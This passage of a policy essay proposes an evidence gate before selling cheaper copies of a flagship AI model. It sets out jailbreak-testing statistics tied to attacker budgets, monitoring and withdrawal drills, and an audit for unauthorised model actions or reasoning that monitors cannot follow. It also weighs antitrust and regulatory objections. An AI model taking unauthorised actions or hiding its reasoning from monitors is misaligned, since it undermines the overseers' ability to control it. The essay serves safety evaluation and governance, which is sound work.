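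Even a perfect perplexity limit would do little to restrict a cheap copy of an existing flagship. A smaller model usually predicts text less accurately than the flagship, so it would pass any limit the flagship had passed.

### An evidence gate for a flagship's abilities at a fifth of the price

Suppose a company sells its flagship model for $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and has given it strong safeguards because of its hacking ability. The company wants to start selling a smaller model in three weeks, with nearly the same general ability, for $2 and $10. A team of embedded evaluators reviews the evidence and can hold the launch.

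| Evidence | Does the flagship's result carry over? | Result that would hold the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trials and other slow studies | Yes, if quick tests show the cheaper model is no more capable in that area | A higher score than the flagship's on a relevant dangerous task |
| Hacking tests on recent flaws | No | The same danger rating as the flagship, with weaker safeguards |
| Refusals and jailbreaks | No | An open universal jailbreak, or a success rate above the agreed limit |
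| Audit of the model's own behaviour | No | More unauthorised actions than the flagship, or reasoning that monitors can't follow |
| Known incidents | Yes, with a check for the same fault | A serious fault that engineers haven't repaired |
| Monitoring under heavy load | No | Alerts that staff can't review in time at the expected level of use |
| Practice run of a withdrawal | Partly | No tested way to restrict the model quickly |

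Evidence that takes a long time to gather can mostly carry over from the flagship to cheaper models, because it is about how much an ability helps people, and the flagship's results already set an upper limit on that. Safeguards are specific to each model, so they can't be carried over.

The lower price also means that jailbreak tests must meet a higher standard. Suppose 60,000 automated attempts to jailbreak the flagship all fail. By the rule of three, evaluators can be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 20,000 works. If an attempt costs $1, a criminal with $1,000 can make 1,000 attempts and has at most about a 5% chance of success. At 20 cents, the same budget buys 5,000 attempts, and the chance of success could be up to 22%. To bring that limit back to 5%, evaluators would need 300,000 attempts without a success.

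Those 300,000 attempts cost the testers $60,000, the same as the 60,000 attempts on the flagship, because each one now costs a fifth as much. Falling prices therefore offset the cost of the extra automated testing they make necessary, but not the cost of the extra human attackers. Repeated automated attempts may also all use similar ideas. The company could also meet the standard by showing that it bans attackers before their thousandth attempt, even if they spread the attempts over many accounts.

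The evaluators should also estimate the total harm. A price cut might increase use fivefold and attract enough new attackers to raise the share of malicious sessions by half. There would then be 7.5 times as many malicious sessions, and the share that gets past the safeguards would have to fall by a factor of 7.5 to keep the number of successes level. If the company can't show such an improvement, the evaluators could accept a smaller launch. They might allow the low price for ordinary work while classifiers send hacking requests to a weaker model, or cap the number of sessions until the first weeks of monitoring data arrive.

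Three weeks could be enough for this programme if the tests are ready when it starts. The main risk to the schedule is the time engineers need to fix serious jailbreaks and testers need to check the fixes.

To cut the price of an unchanged model, the company would need only the evidence that depends on scale: the stricter jailbreak standard, the monitoring test and a check of recent incidents. Gathering this evidence might take a few days, and OpenAI could have done it for GPT-5.6 Luna in July without seriously delaying the discount.

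### Objections to gating access

OpenAI has objected that government previews keep useful tools from defenders and ordinary users. That harm is real, but it is limited when the new model is a cheaper copy of an existing one, because customers can still buy the flagship. A firm that spends $10,000 a month on the flagship would miss about $5,600 in savings if a three-week gate delayed an 80% discount. Approved defenders could receive the cheaper model first. Neither option helps hospitals and small companies that can't afford the flagship and don't belong to any trusted access tier. A gate of several months would be hard to justify to them, especially if attackers already had something comparable.

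Rivals may also offer similar capabilities while a developer withholds access. Years earlier, *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made a form of this argument, saying that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year while the number of developers grows, so stopping it would require something like global surveillance. For access, the answer is to keep the hold short. With open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking, a three-week hold uses between a tenth and a sixth of the time before an unprotected equivalent is likely to appear. The hold should end early if one appears during it.

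The problem is worse for capability limits, because they slow the leaders while developers outside the agreement continue. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models 8 points behind the best closed ones in early 2026. If a perplexity cap halved the leaders' progress to about 7 points a year and the followers continued at 14, the followers would catch up in a little over a year. They might slow down too, since they would have fewer new ideas and answers to copy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's reply on China, which is that the United States has other ways to slow Chinese developers and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" among American companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits alone can therefore lose much of its lead.

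Gates may favour large companies, which can pay for evaluators, safety cases and legal advice. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it down. This is a strong argument against letting Anthropic judge its own release pause, but it applies only weakly to a gate that a public body runs. A government could apply the gate only above a certain level of ability and pay for shared tests, so that a small company with an ordinary model would not have to provide evidence. Exempting companies by revenue would be a mistake, since a small company can publish the weights of a dangerous model.

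Companies can game the evidence for wider access as well as the evidence for capability. They can train a model on a known test, choose a flattering comparison, or define the launch so that it falls outside the rule. Private tests and embedded evaluators make this harder, and evaluators can also look for results that the company left out. The threat of lawsuits may help too. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that compliance with a safety law shouldn't protect a company from liability, and that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas. Under that approach, a company that gained wider access with misleading evidence could still be liable for the harm.

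Competition law is the most awkward obstacle to making price cuts depend on safety evidence. Competitors who agree to delay products or limit output may break American antitrust law, and an agreement to delay price cuts would look very much like price-fixing, even if its purpose was safety. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Companies can avoid part of the problem by acting separately, as Kaplan suggests they could with perplexity limits, and by publishing their tests without discussing prices or launch dates with each other. But each company would then bear the cost of waiting while its rivals were free to sell.

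A law that applied the same evidence requirement to every developer would remove both difficulties. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in the United States, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The White House might still oppose them. Until a law passes, a company that wants to cut a price can decide for itself whether it has enough evidence.
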